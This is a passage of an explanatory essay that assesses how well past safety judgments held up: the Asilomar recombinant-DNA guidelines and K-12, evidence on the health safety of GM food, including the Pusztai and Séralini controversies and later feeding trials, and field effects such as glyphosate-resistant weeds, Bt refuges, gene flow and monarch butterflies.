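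In January 1979 NIH brought in revised guidelines that exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and set out a procedure for further changes. That September its advisory committee voted to exempt most work with K-12 as well. A Harvard microbiologist on the committee urged Fredrickson to reconsider, pointing out that weakened strains had survived in human volunteers better than expected, and that K-12 had lasted longer than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. Nobody had tested whether K-12 could pass plasmids to the anaerobes that make up most of the gut's bacteria. He also thought researchers should study wild E. coli, because if even wild strains rarely passed on their plasmids, everyone could be more confident about K-12.

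He had another reason to distrust the committee's reassurances. Its members had just considered a proposal to send cloned pieces of the foot-and-mouth virus from a high-containment laboratory on Plum Island, New York, to a company in California. They heard that the last US outbreak had been in 1929. They learned from a lay member, only after voting, that animals near the Plum Island laboratory had caught the disease the year before. The experts on the project had not mentioned it.

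These were fair criticisms of the evidence, but none of them made the original chain of events plausible again. A strain that survives for a week instead of two days still has to acquire the ability to spread and cause disease. One of the scientists behind the 1974 letter gave a better account of what had changed. The group had imagined researchers using many strains of E. coli, some of them able to settle in the gut, with plasmids that moved easily between bacteria. If they had known that almost everyone would use K-12 and plasmids that tend not to move, they would probably not have raised the alarm in the way they did. The work was therefore safe partly because researchers chose K-12, as the pause and the guidelines had encouraged them to do.

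NIH relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s. Susan Wright, a historian who interviewed many of the people involved, attributes this more to commercial and political pressure than to the science, because much uncertainty remained. She compares the United States with Britain, where laboratory workers' trade unions had seats on the regulating committee and the policy differed for a couple of years. After 1978, worries about foreign competition helped bring the British rules back into line with the American ones. Such pressure can explain why governments acted when they did, but it does not make the feeding trials or the mouse experiments less sound.

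### How well has the judgment held up?

In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that "literally millions of experiments" had been carried out without incident, and that the technology had caused no documented hazard to public health. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of the research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. This record is far more informative than the 250 studies available in 1977. If a million similar experiments cause no accidents, the risk of an accident in each one is unlikely to be more than about three in a million.

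That calculation has two weaknesses. First, most of the experiments involved genes that nobody would expect to be dangerous, so the average is a poor guide to the riskier few. Second, doctors would very probably have noticed a new epidemic, but they could easily have missed a few extra stomach upsets among laboratory workers, or a cancer that appeared decades later. The record is therefore excellent evidence against the catastrophe that the 1974 letter raised, but weaker evidence against minor harm.

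The claim that K-12 could not cause an epidemic has held up well. The feared disaster has not happened, and evidence from volunteers, mice and genetics supports the reasons for not expecting it. It is harder to say the same of the judgment made at Asilomar, that the work was acceptably safe if laboratories took the agreed precautions, because the ordinary experiments turned out to be nearly harmless and the precautions never had to stop anything dangerous.

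In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) doubts that the safety measures would have made enough difference. The weakened bacteria, an important part of the containment, were less crippled than scientists believed. She gives the example of a germ that escapes about once a month and safety measures that halve the chance of an outbreak. The measures would halve the problem if the germ caused only a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster a little if it could destroy civilization. Grace also points out that the scientists badly wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and she is unsure whether they would have stopped if the evidence of danger had been worrying but inconclusive.

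The early caution was still reasonable. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He thinks Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. The delay mattered because the same research later produced medicines, but it was worth accepting to find out whether a new kind of infection was possible. The decision looks worse if one gives more weight to what bacteriologists like Anderson already knew. If more of them had attended the conference, the right answer about K-12 might have come two years sooner.

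### What the verdict never covered

The organizers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, although one of the panels warned about them and recommended an international ban. The evidence about K-12 doesn't apply to weapons, because an attacker would start with an organism that already spreads and kills, and would try to make it worse. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace's institute decades later that natural germs still made more promising weapons than engineered ones. That judgment depends on what weapon-makers can do at the time, so it could stop being true.

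The verdict does not extend to all accidents either. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added one mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects only rodents. The altered virus unexpectedly killed many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. One added gene cannot turn K-12 into an epidemic germ because K-12 lacks almost everything else it would need, whereas mousepox already had the rest.

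Asilomar also did not settle whether the later uses of gene splicing in medicine and farming were safe. Scientists had to judge those uses separately, and some children in gene therapy trials developed leukaemia because of the treatment. GM crops raised different questions because farmers plant them in open fields.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that very few people could do recombinant DNA work in 1975, which made it possible to keep the work more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he thinks the stakes are much higher. John Marken of Caltech described plans for microbes that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. The containment rules of the 1970s assumed that altered bacteria would stay in the laboratory,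 but these microbes would have to survive outside it to be useful.

Some of the same community are now asking for a new moratorium, this time on work towards making mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody had made one by the time of the meeting. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, belongs to a group that has called for the moratorium. The immune system recognizes germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to detect or destroy a mirror-image bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect it.

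A mirror-image bacterium might be harmless, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness for it to digest. But it might be able to live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The arguments that K-12 was safe are of little help in judging this risk. K-12 was a weak strain that laboratories had used for fifty years, and its relatives had been exchanging genes in nature all along, whereas no mirror-image organism is known to have existed. Researchers could feed K-12 to volunteers and watch it disappear within days, but they would have to make a mirror-image bacterium before they could test it that way.

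## Is food from genetically modified crops as safe as experts said?

Laboratories could keep recombinant bacteria behind airlocks, but GM crops grow in open fields and people eat them. Critics worried less about an epidemic than about a familiar food becoming slightly poisonous or causing new allergies, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice.

Most scientific bodies that have examined the question have concluded that approved GM foods pose no greater risk to health than their conventional counterparts. The evidence against large or quick harms is strong, but it is weaker against small or slow ones, which are also very hard to rule out for ordinary food.

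### Safe compared with what?

Plants defend themselves with chemicals, so ordinary food contains natural poisons. Green potato skin can cause vomiting, and cassava can cause cyanide poisoning if cooks don't prepare it properly. Breeders sometimes raise the levels of these poisons by accident. In the 1980s Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much of one such poison. The National Academies concluded in 2004 that genetic engineering was no more likely to cause unintended changes than the range of conventional methods, some of which use radiation or chemicals to produce mutations.

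This is the main reason for comparing a GM crop with its conventional relatives, an approach called substantial equivalence. Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, treats the comparison as the start of an assessment and warns that it does not imply absolute safety. The comparison can also miss a risk that is tiny for each person but large in total. If a billion people ate a food that gave one in a million of them a serious illness each year, it would cause a thousand extra cases a year, and none of the usual tests could detect them.

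### How regulators assess a crop

The company that develops a crop normally tests it and submits the results. It first compares the crop's composition with that of a nearly identical plant without the new gene. Dow AgroSciences, for example, measured 62 components of a soybean that tolerates two weedkillers. The GM beans differed significantly from ordinary ones in 16 components but not in 29 others. Chance alone would produce only two or three such differences in 45 comparisons, so most were probably real. Dow considered them unimportant because they were small and within the normal range for soybeans.

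This method is good at finding changes in known nutrients and poisons, but it will miss a substance that nobody thought to measure. Newer techniques can measure thousands of a plant's molecules at once. In most cases the National Academies committee examined, GM plants differed less from their conventional counterparts than conventional varieties differed from one another.

The second step is to test the protein that the inserted gene produces. Many GM crops make a Bt toxin, a protein from a soil bacterium that kills certain insects. Animals that ate one of these proteins, at a dose equivalent to about a quarter of a cup for a 90-kilogram person, showed no sign of poisoning. Poisonous proteins usually act quickly and at low doses, so a short test with a huge dose is a reasonable way to find them. This test is less useful when the new gene is meant to change the plant's chemistry, which may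 alter many substances at once.

Allergies are harder to predict because no animal test predicts them reliably. Developers check whether the gene comes from a food that causes allergies and whether the protein resembles a known allergen. If so, they can test the protein against blood from people with that allergy. They also check whether artificial stomach fluid breaks the protein down, since many allergens resist digestion. But some allergens do break down, and the artificial fluid is more acidic than the stomachs of many people, including those who take drugs for heartburn. None of these checks can reliably identify a new allergen. In 2004 the National Academies recommended looking for new allergies after crops went on sale, but by 2016 nobody had started.

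Finally, researchers may feed the whole food to rats, usually for 90 days. This is the only one of the three methods that could reveal a harmful substance nobody had thought of, but it is not very sensitive. Toxicologists can give a rat hundreds of times the pesticide dose a person would swallow, but they cannot do this with maize, because a rat can eat only so much of it and still have a balanced diet.

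One experiment suggests that such a test can miss harm. Researchers engineered rice to produce a kidney-bean protein known to be toxic, and made the rice 60% of some rats' diet for 90 days. They found no meaningful difference between these rats and rats that ate ordinary rice. When they added more of the protein to the food in purified form, it affected the rats' intestines, stomachs and pancreases. The protein in the rice may have been harmless at that dose, or the test may have been too weak to detect the harm. The National Academies committee estimated that a study of typical size could detect a rise in white blood cells only if it was about 25% or more.

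Some studies have been weaker still. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM food for the EU, rejected a 90-day rat study of a maize called T25 partly because it had only two cages of each sex for each diet. Each cage held five rats, according to *Assessment of genetically modified maize NK603 × T25 × DAS‐40278‐9 and subcombinations*. Rats that share a cage also share food and infections, so statisticians count each cage as one result. The study therefore had only two independent results per sex for each diet, and the company had to provide a new study with eight.

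EFSA's experts don't think every crop needs a feeding study. In *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804*, they found no sign of an unintended change that would justify one, but EU law required the company to submit one anyway. The National Academies committee thought the European Commission had made these studies compulsory partly in response to citizens' concerns.

### Two possible allergens

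In the 1990s a seed company added a Brazil-nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Brazil nuts cause severe allergies in some people, so researchers tested the beans against blood from people with the allergy. Antibodies in the blood reacted to the new protein. The company could not guarantee that the beans would stay out of human food, so it dropped the project before selling any.

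The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was less cautious with StarLink, a maize that produced a Bt toxin called Cry9C. This protein broke down slowly in artificial stomach fluid, which suggested it might cause allergies. The agency therefore approved the maize for animals but not for people. In 2000 a coalition of campaign groups paid for tests of taco shells and found StarLink in them. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and StarLink's maker, Aventis, withdrew it.

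The laboratory test had worked as intended in both cases. The approval of StarLink failed because it depended on farmers, grain stores and mills keeping StarLink apart from other maize that looked the same. The EPA could have foreseen this, since the developers of the Brazil-nut soybean already had. The EPA has since refused to approve a Bt crop for animals unless it is also fit for people.

Some people reported allergic reactions after eating maize products. US health officials tested blood from some of them and found no antibodies to StarLink's Cry9C protein, although they could not completely rule out an allergy. The StarLink case is therefore weak evidence that GM food is dangerous, but it strongly suggests that an unapproved crop can enter the food supply without regulators noticing.

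### What happened to the people and animals that ate it

Americans began eating much more GM food after 1996, when farmers first planted GM soybeans and maize on a large scale. People in Britain and the rest of western Europe ate very little of it. The National Academies committee used this difference as a rough natural experiment. If GM food had caused a large increase in a disease, that disease should have become more common in North America but not in western Europe.

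The committee found no such pattern. Breast cancer became more common in both regions, while cervical cancer did not increase in either. Autism diagnoses and signs of food allergy rose sharply in both the United States and Britain. Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, had begun to rise before 1996, and no farmers were growing GM wheat commercially. American obesity rates did not climb faster after GM crops arrived, and they levelled off around 2009.

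This comparison makes a large epidemic caused by GM food very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect. Nobody recorded how much GM food each person ate. Cancers can take decades to appear, and something else might have lowered American rates enough to hide an increase. Doctors also changed how they diagnosed some of these diseases, and the allergy figures came from household surveys in one country and hospital admissions in the other. The committee acknowledged these problems and pointed out that it had little other evidence apart from animal experiments.

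Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Genetically modified foods and human health*, tried a similar approach in 27 countries. They compared the year in which the trend in each cancer changed with the year in which the country first authorised GM food. They found no consistent link, but their method could hardly have found one. A country may authorise GM food long before its people eat much of it. The cancer data also covered only 1990 to 2020, so most of the years in which a trend could change came after authorisation in a country that authorised GM food in 1996, but before it in a country that waited until 2015. For all cancers combined, the trend changed on average about seven years after authorisation in the countries that authorised GM food early, and 14 years before it in the latest ones. The limited span of the data could produce that pattern whether or not GM food caused cancer.

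Farm animals provide better evidence because they eat far more GM food than people do. Van Eenennaam (2013), in *GMOs in animal agriculture*, estimated that animals consumed over 70% of the harvested GM crop. In 2014 she and Amy Young examined health and growth records of American livestock from 1983 to 2011, when farmers switched from entirely conventional feed to mostly GM feed. According to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, more than 100 billion American animals ate such feed in one decade.

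The animals' health and growth improved steadily throughout the period, probably because farming methods improved. GM feed caused no visible setback. Farmers lose money when animals grow slowly or fall ill, so they had good reason to notice a problem. A poison that acted within weeks or months would very probably have shown up. But most chickens live for less than two months, and farmers slaughter most other livestock young, so these records could not reveal a disease that develops in old age. The general improvement could also have hidden a small harm.

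### Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes contained a gene for a snowdrop protein that protects plants from insects. His institute suspended him, and in 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work too flawed to support his conclusions.

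*The Lancet* published part of the research later that year. Pusztai and Stanley Ewen reported changes in the gut linings of rats that had eaten the GM potatoes. Ordinary potatoes with the snowdrop protein mixed in did not have all the same effects, so the two researchers suspected that the genetic engineering itself had caused some of the changes. This claim mattered because it could have applied to every GM crop.

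But the experiment used only six rats in each group, and the GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in their levels of starch and other nutrients as well as in the new protein. The nutrient differences could have affected the gut, and potatoes are a poor diet for rats anyway. The institute's harsh treatment of Pusztai made it look as if someone wanted to silence him, and carefully repeating the experiment would have been a better response. The potatoes were experimental and never went on sale. If a company had tried to sell them, the comparison of their composition should have raised questions before anyone ate them.

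### Séralini's rats

A much larger controversy began in September 2012, when the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published photographs of rats with very large tumours. They had studied NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, they describe dividing 200 rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females. Three groups ate NK603 maize that had been sprayed with Roundup, three ate unsprayed NK603 maize, three drank water containing Roundup, and one was the control. The experiment lasted two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan.

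Two of the ten control females died early, compared with up to seven of ten in some treated groups. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops tumours without any treatment, and with only ten rats of each sex on each diet, a few extra tumours could easily be due to chance. All nine treated groups of females were also compared with the same ten controls, so if those controls happened to be unusually healthy, every treated group would look worse.

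In a later study of a less tumour-prone strain, 44% of untreated females developed breast tumours. If the treatments did nothing and every treated female had that same risk, a rough calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one of the nine treated groups of ten would contain seven or more rats with tumours.

International guidelines call for at least 50 rats of each sex per group in a cancer study. Séralini and his colleagues explained in *Republished study* that they had not set out to study cancer, because earlier reviews gave them no reason to expect it. They wanted to know whether small liver and kidney changes, which they believed they had found in data from the maize's developer, Monsanto, would turn into disease. That is a fair reason for the design, but it does not make the tumour results more reliable.

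Séralini's group had a stronger argument when it criticised Monsanto's study, which used the same strain of rat, lasted only 90 days and included blood tests on only ten rats in each group. A sample too small to show that maize is harmful is also too small to show that it is safe.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive, an unusual reason for a retraction. Séralini's supporters pointed out that a former Monsanto scientist had joined the journal's editorial board earlier that year. Another journal republished the study in 2014. The National Academies committee heard from Séralini in person, examined his paper and concluded that it was inconclusive and used the wrong statistics.

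### The follow-up trials

The European Commission and the French government paid for larger experiments. In the first, a European project called GRACE, researchers fed rats MON810, a maize that makes a Bt toxin. *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014) found no harmful effects. GRACE eventually ran four 90-day trials and a one-year trial, with 10 to 20 rats of each sex on each diet, according to *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*. Researchers in the French project, GMO90+, fed rats MON810 or NK603 for six months and also found no meaningful harm.

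G-TwYST, another European project, tested Séralini's main claim most directly. Its researchers fed NK603 maize to rats for two years, with 50 of each sex on each diet for the cancer study. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) compared a control diet with four diets containing 11% or 33% GM maize. Farmers had sprayed some of the GM maize with Roundup. The GM maize did not increase the rate of tumours.

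One less reassuring result was that 28 of the 50 male rats that ate the most sprayed GM maize died early, compared with 18 of the 50 control males. Steinberg and colleagues attributed this to weight gain, which is known to make pituitary tumours appear sooner in rats. Those tumours killed 17 males in the GM group and 12 in the control group, so they account for only half of the ten extra deaths. Chance probably explains much of the rest. The study compared four GM diets with the control diet in each sex, and eight comparisons have about a one in three chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck. Females on the same diet died less often than the control females, though that could also be due to chance.

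Even this trial could detect only fairly large effects. If a disease normally affected 10% of rats, the maize would have had to more than triple that rate for the researchers to have a good chance of noticing. For a disease that normally affected 1%, the maize would have had to multiply the rate by 16. Doubling the number of rats would have helped little. Steinberg and colleagues concluded that long feeding studies are not worth doing unless something specific in the crop gives reason for concern.

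Newer studies have not changed these conclusions much. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Relative safety of glyphosate-resistant maize (CC-2) in rats*, fed a different GM maize to pregnant rats and to their young until 90 days after weaning. They found no difference in pregnancies, growth or behaviour, though some blood measurements differed. A review of 58 feeding studies, *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, also reported that some measurements differed in animals on GM diets. Such differences deserve follow-up, but they do not show that an animal is ill. Studies that measure dozens of things will usually find some differences by chance.

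*Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, another recent review, found that scientists now generally regard the direct risk to health as negligible. But most of the feeding studies it covered lasted between 26 and 90 days, so it adds little evidence about diseases that develop slowly.

### Do scientists agree?

In 2015 the ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published a statement, which about 300 people signed, arguing that there was no scientific consensus on the safety of GM crops. They objected that companies had paid for much of the research, that most studies were too short, that some had found signs of harm, and that nobody had followed the health of people who ate GM food. They wanted regulators to judge each crop separately and to stop calling GM food safe in general.

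The National Academies committee cited Hilbeck and colleagues among the critics of regulators' safety tests, and it shared some of their concerns. It found that animal studies were often too small and that researchers seldom explained how large a difference would have to be to matter. It also declined to give a general verdict on all GM crops. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a more recent review, likewise concluded that approved GM foods are no more hazardous in themselves than conventional ones, but that each modification needs its own assessment. The critics and the expert reviews are therefore closer on the need for case-by-case assessment than the argument about "consensus" suggests.

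The two sides disagree about whether the evidence is good enough for the crops already on sale. Hilbeck's objection about funding has weakened since 2015, because public money paid for the GRACE, G-TwYST and GMO90+ studies. In 2016, the Russian researchers Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov reanalysed several well-known studies that had reported harm, and found that the apparent harm disappeared after they allowed for the number of comparisons in each study. The complaint about human health studies is still fair, since comparing whole countries is a poor substitute for following individuals. But following individuals would be very hard in the United States, where GM ingredients are in so many foods that few people know how much of them they eat.

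Critics have also questioned the National Academies' independence. HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016) reported that the campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the institution of taking money from biotechnology firms and choosing scientists who favoured GM crops. Charitable foundations, the US Department of Agriculture and the institution itself paid for the 2016 study. The department also promotes American farming, so it was not a neutral sponsor. However, the committee listed the funders of the research it cited, so readers could check for bias.

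A large majority of scientists accept the comparative claim about approved foods. A small minority consider the tests too weak to support it, but their dissent does not show that there is no consensus. The majority has the better case because several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses support its view. Rat studies cannot detect rare diseases and livestock records cannot detect slow ones, but only an unusual harm would go undetected in both, in comparisons of the foods' composition and in trends in human disease.

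### Why much of the public is unconvinced

The Pew Research Center (2015) found that 88% of the members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. This was the widest gap between the two groups on any scientific issue in the survey. Two-thirds of the public thought that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects. Most of the society's members surveyed were not specialists in food safety, so the 88% figure shows how widely scientists accept the specialists' judgment but does not independently confirm it.

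Pew found similar doubts elsewhere in 2020. In the typical country of the 20 it surveyed, 48% thought GM food unsafe, 13% thought it safe, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. Some of this distrust had causes outside the science of GM food. In Britain, the first GM products reached the shops in 1996, just as the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. The first GM crops also mainly helped farmers, and the food was usually no tastier or more nutritious, so a shopper could reasonably refuse it even if the risk was tiny.

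European governments responded with strict rules, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they also covered gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which loosens the rules by dividing plants made with such "new genomic techniques" into two categories. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the first category covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, the law will treat it like a conventional one. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

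The new rules should apply from 2028, two years after they enter into force. They come closer to the National Academies' view that a plant's risk depends more on its traits than on how it was made. Opponents see them as a loss of protection, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported the complaint that Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* points out that the reform leaves patent disputes unsettled and does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microbes. Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides be kept out of the first category, however small the genetic change. Most GM crops already have these traits, and much of the remaining argument about these crops concerns their effects on farmland.

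## What did genetically modified crops do in the field?

Most GM crops survive a weedkiller, make a Bt toxin or do both. In the 1990s, developers and regulators gave separate assurances about farmland and food. Their most confident assurance about farmland was that weeds would not become resistant to Roundup, and it was wrong within a few years. Other assurances held up better. Scientists still disagree about whether Roundup causes cancer.

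### How spraying bred resistant weeds

Roundup's traditional active ingredient, glyphosate, blocks an enzyme that nearly all plants need to make some amino acids. Monsanto gave soybeans a bacterial version of the enzyme, one that glyphosate does not block. Farmers could then spray a whole field during the growing season and kill almost every plant except the crop.

Spraying gives a large advantage to any weed that is already resistant. Suppose one plant in 100 million has a mutation that lets it survive, and each year's spraying kills 95% of the other weeds. If all survivors leave the same number of seeds, the ratio of resistant to ordinary plants rises 20-fold every year. After five years, resistant plants still make up only about 3% of the weeds, and the farmer may notice nothing. After seven years they make up over 90%, and the spray has almost stopped working. In real fields, dormant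 seeds in the soil slow this down. Farmers can slow it further by using several weedkillers, because a plant that survives one will usually die from another.

Even a rare mutation is likely to appear among the weeds when a crop covers a large area. According to Iowa State University Extension's *Are Roundup Ready weeds in your future?*, farmers planted about 27 million acres of Roundup-tolerant soybeans in 1998. With just one weed per square metre, about a thousand weeds in that area would carry a mutation found in one plant in 100 million.

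When Monsanto asked the US Department of Agriculture to approve the soybeans in 1993, it discussed weed resistance in two paragraphs. Charles reports in *Why Monsanto Thought Weeds Would Never Defeat Roundup* that the company claimed several university scientists thought it "highly unlikely" that the crop would make resistance a problem. The department approved the soybeans the next year.

Bradshaw, Padgette and two other Monsanto scientists later explained the reasoning in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997). Farmers had used glyphosate widely for years without one verified case of a weed evolving resistance in the field. Researchers had also struggled to breed resistant crops in the laboratory, even when they deliberately caused mutations, so resistance seemed unlikely to evolve naturally.

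Both arguments had flaws. Glyphosate's clean record came from a time when it still killed crops, so farmers mostly sprayed it before planting or between trees. The new soybeans let them spray the same weeds every summer, often with no other herbicide. The laboratory work was also a poor guide to what weeds could do. Some weeds did change the enzyme, but Palmer amaranth, one of the worst weeds in American cotton, evolved dozens of extra copies of the normal gene and made more of the enzyme than the spray could block.

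The first glyphosate-resistant weed turned up before Bradshaw and colleagues' paper appeared. Iowa State University Extension's *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance* identifies it as ryegrass in an Australian orchard in 1996. Horseweed, found in Delaware, was the first weed to become resistant in Roundup-tolerant soybeans. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) counted 24 glyphosate-resistant species, 16 of which had appeared in Roundup-tolerant crops. The other eight show that resistance comes from heavy spraying and does not require a GM crop, although GM crops made heavy spraying much more attractive.

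CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox*, a 2026 guide for farm suppliers, reports "dozens" of glyphosate-resistant weed species. The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database (2026) listed 274 species in April, but that total includes resistance to any herbicide, and many of those weeds have nothing to do with GM crops. In a survey from the early 2010s, reported by AgriBusiness Global, American farmers said glyphosate-resistant weeds had infested 61.2 million acres, nearly double the area in 2010.

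Companies responded with crops that tolerate other weedkillers, and weeds are now becoming resistant to those too. AgWeb's *End of an Era?* reports that waterhemp in Illinois has become resistant to glufosinate, which for many farmers was the last dependable spray against it once the crop was up. Michigan State University's *2026 Status of herbicide-resistant weeds in Michigan* describes waterhemp that resists 2,4-D, another weedkiller that the newer crops tolerate.

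### Why refuges slowed resistant insects

Insects can evolve resistance to Bt crops in the same way, but here regulators planned for it. From the start, the EPA required American farmers to plant some of their land with ordinary crops as a "refuge", where insects vulnerable to Bt could survive.

This works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on the crop. If one in 1,000 copies of the gene is the resistant version, about one insect in 500 carries a single resistant copy, but only one in a million carries two. A crop that makes enough toxin kills all but that one in a million. If refuges cover a fifth of the land, about 250,000 insects emerge from them for every resistant survivor in the Bt fields. The survivor will almost certainly mate with one of these, and their young will inherit only one resistant copy and die on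 the Bt crop. Without refuges, the few survivors mate with each other and all their young are resistant.

This reasoning has been tested in the field on pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, found that farmers in the southwestern United States delayed resistance by planting refuges from 1996 to 2005. The farmers then helped eradicate the pest from the region with Bt cotton, releases of sterile moths and other methods. In India, farmers planted few refuges, and resistance became widespread even to cotton that makes two Bt toxins.

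Chinese farmers unintentionally created refuges when they saved money by planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. A quarter of such seeds inherit no Bt gene, so every field contained its own refuge, and the low level of resistance that had already appeared declined. This is unusually good evidence for the theory because the farmers were not trying to manage resistance and had no reason to take other precautions against it.

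Refuges work less well when the crop's dose of toxin is too low. Bt maize that targets the western corn rootworm never killed nearly all of the insects, so those with some resistance could survive and breed. For this reason, most members of an outside panel advising the EPA in 2002 wanted refuges to cover half the land. The agency required 20%, and by 2009 resistant rootworms were damaging Bt maize in Iowa.

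*Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2017) calls resistance "practical" when more than half of a pest population is resistant and the crop works less well in the field. It counts each combination of pest, country and toxin as one case. Courthouse News reported that cases of practical resistance rose from three in 2005 to 16 in 2016. *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) found 26 cases by 2020.

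The number of cases under study also grew, from 36 to 73, so the share with practical resistance fell from 44% to 36%. In 30 of the 73 cases, the insects were as vulnerable as ever. Between 1996 and 2019, the area planted with Bt crops grew from 1 million hectares to 109 million, and the crops reduced farmers' reliance on insecticide sprays. The judgment that Bt crops could stay useful if farmers planted enough refuges has therefore held up fairly well, although the assumption that farmers would plant them has often proved wrong.

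### What happened when genes escaped

Pollen can carry an inserted gene to a wild relative of the crop. This does harm only if the two plants grow close together, flower at the same time and produce fertile offspring, and the gene helps the wild plant enough to make it a worse weed. Maize and soybeans have no close wild relatives in most places where Americans grow them. A gene for tolerating weedkiller also gives little advantage to a plant that nobody sprays.

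Genes did escape where these conditions were easier to meet, so any promise that they would not spread was wrong. Canadian canola, which readily crosses with neighbouring plants, picked up tolerance to several weedkillers within a few years. In Oregon in 2003, pollen from test fields of a Roundup-tolerant lawn grass fertilised other grass up to 21 kilometres away, and the altered grass still grows wild in the region.

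The National Academies committee accepted in 2016 that genes had spread, but found no example of a gene from a GM crop reaching a wild relative and harming the environment. This is partly because developers did not sell some of the riskier combinations. When Allison Snow and her colleagues bred a Bt gene into wild sunflowers, the plants suffered less insect damage and produced up to 55% more seeds. Bt sunflowers were never sold, so the good record provides little evidence about what they would have done.

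### Monarch butterflies, pollen and milkweed

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields. The researchers dusted milkweed leaves with Bt pollen, and 44% of the caterpillars that ate them died within four days. None died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen.

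The experiment showed that Bt pollen could poison monarchs, but not how much pollen wild caterpillars ate, because the researchers had matched the dusting by eye to leaves from maize fields and had not measured it. Several teams then measured pollen in the field and published their results together in 2001. Pollen from the most common types of Bt maize did no detectable short-term harm at the densities they found on milkweed. One type, Event 176, was toxic enough to cause concern, but it made up less than 2% of American maize and its makers were already withdrawing it.

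Short tests could have missed slower effects. In 2004, Galen Dively and colleagues reported that when caterpillars ate milkweed naturally dusted with pollen throughout their development, about 24% fewer became adults. But most monarchs breed in other places or at other times, so the researchers estimated that the pollen would kill only about an additional 0.6% of caterpillars across the Corn Belt. The concern about pollen was close to a false alarm, but it was useful because it led scientists to collect the missing data.

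Roundup-tolerant crops also affected monarchs through the use of glyphosate, which killed milkweed that had survived older methods of weeding. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the American Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, mostly from farm fields, and that the region's production of monarchs fell by 81%.

It is uncertain how much of the butterfly's decline this explains. Logging in Mexico, where many monarchs spend the winter, bad weather and insecticides may also have contributed, and a study of museum specimens suggested that both monarchs and milkweed had been declining since about the 1950s. The National Academies committee did not think researchers had shown that glyphosate was the cause. Still, it seems hard to believe that removing so much of the caterpillars' only food had no effect. Regulators could correctly judge whether the new maize was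 toxic to butterflies and still miss any harm from the loss of milkweed, because that loss came from how well another GM crop worked.

### Does glyphosate cause cancer?

GM crops greatly increased the use of glyphosate, so its safety is part of their record in the field. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". But regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer (Hjelmaas 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

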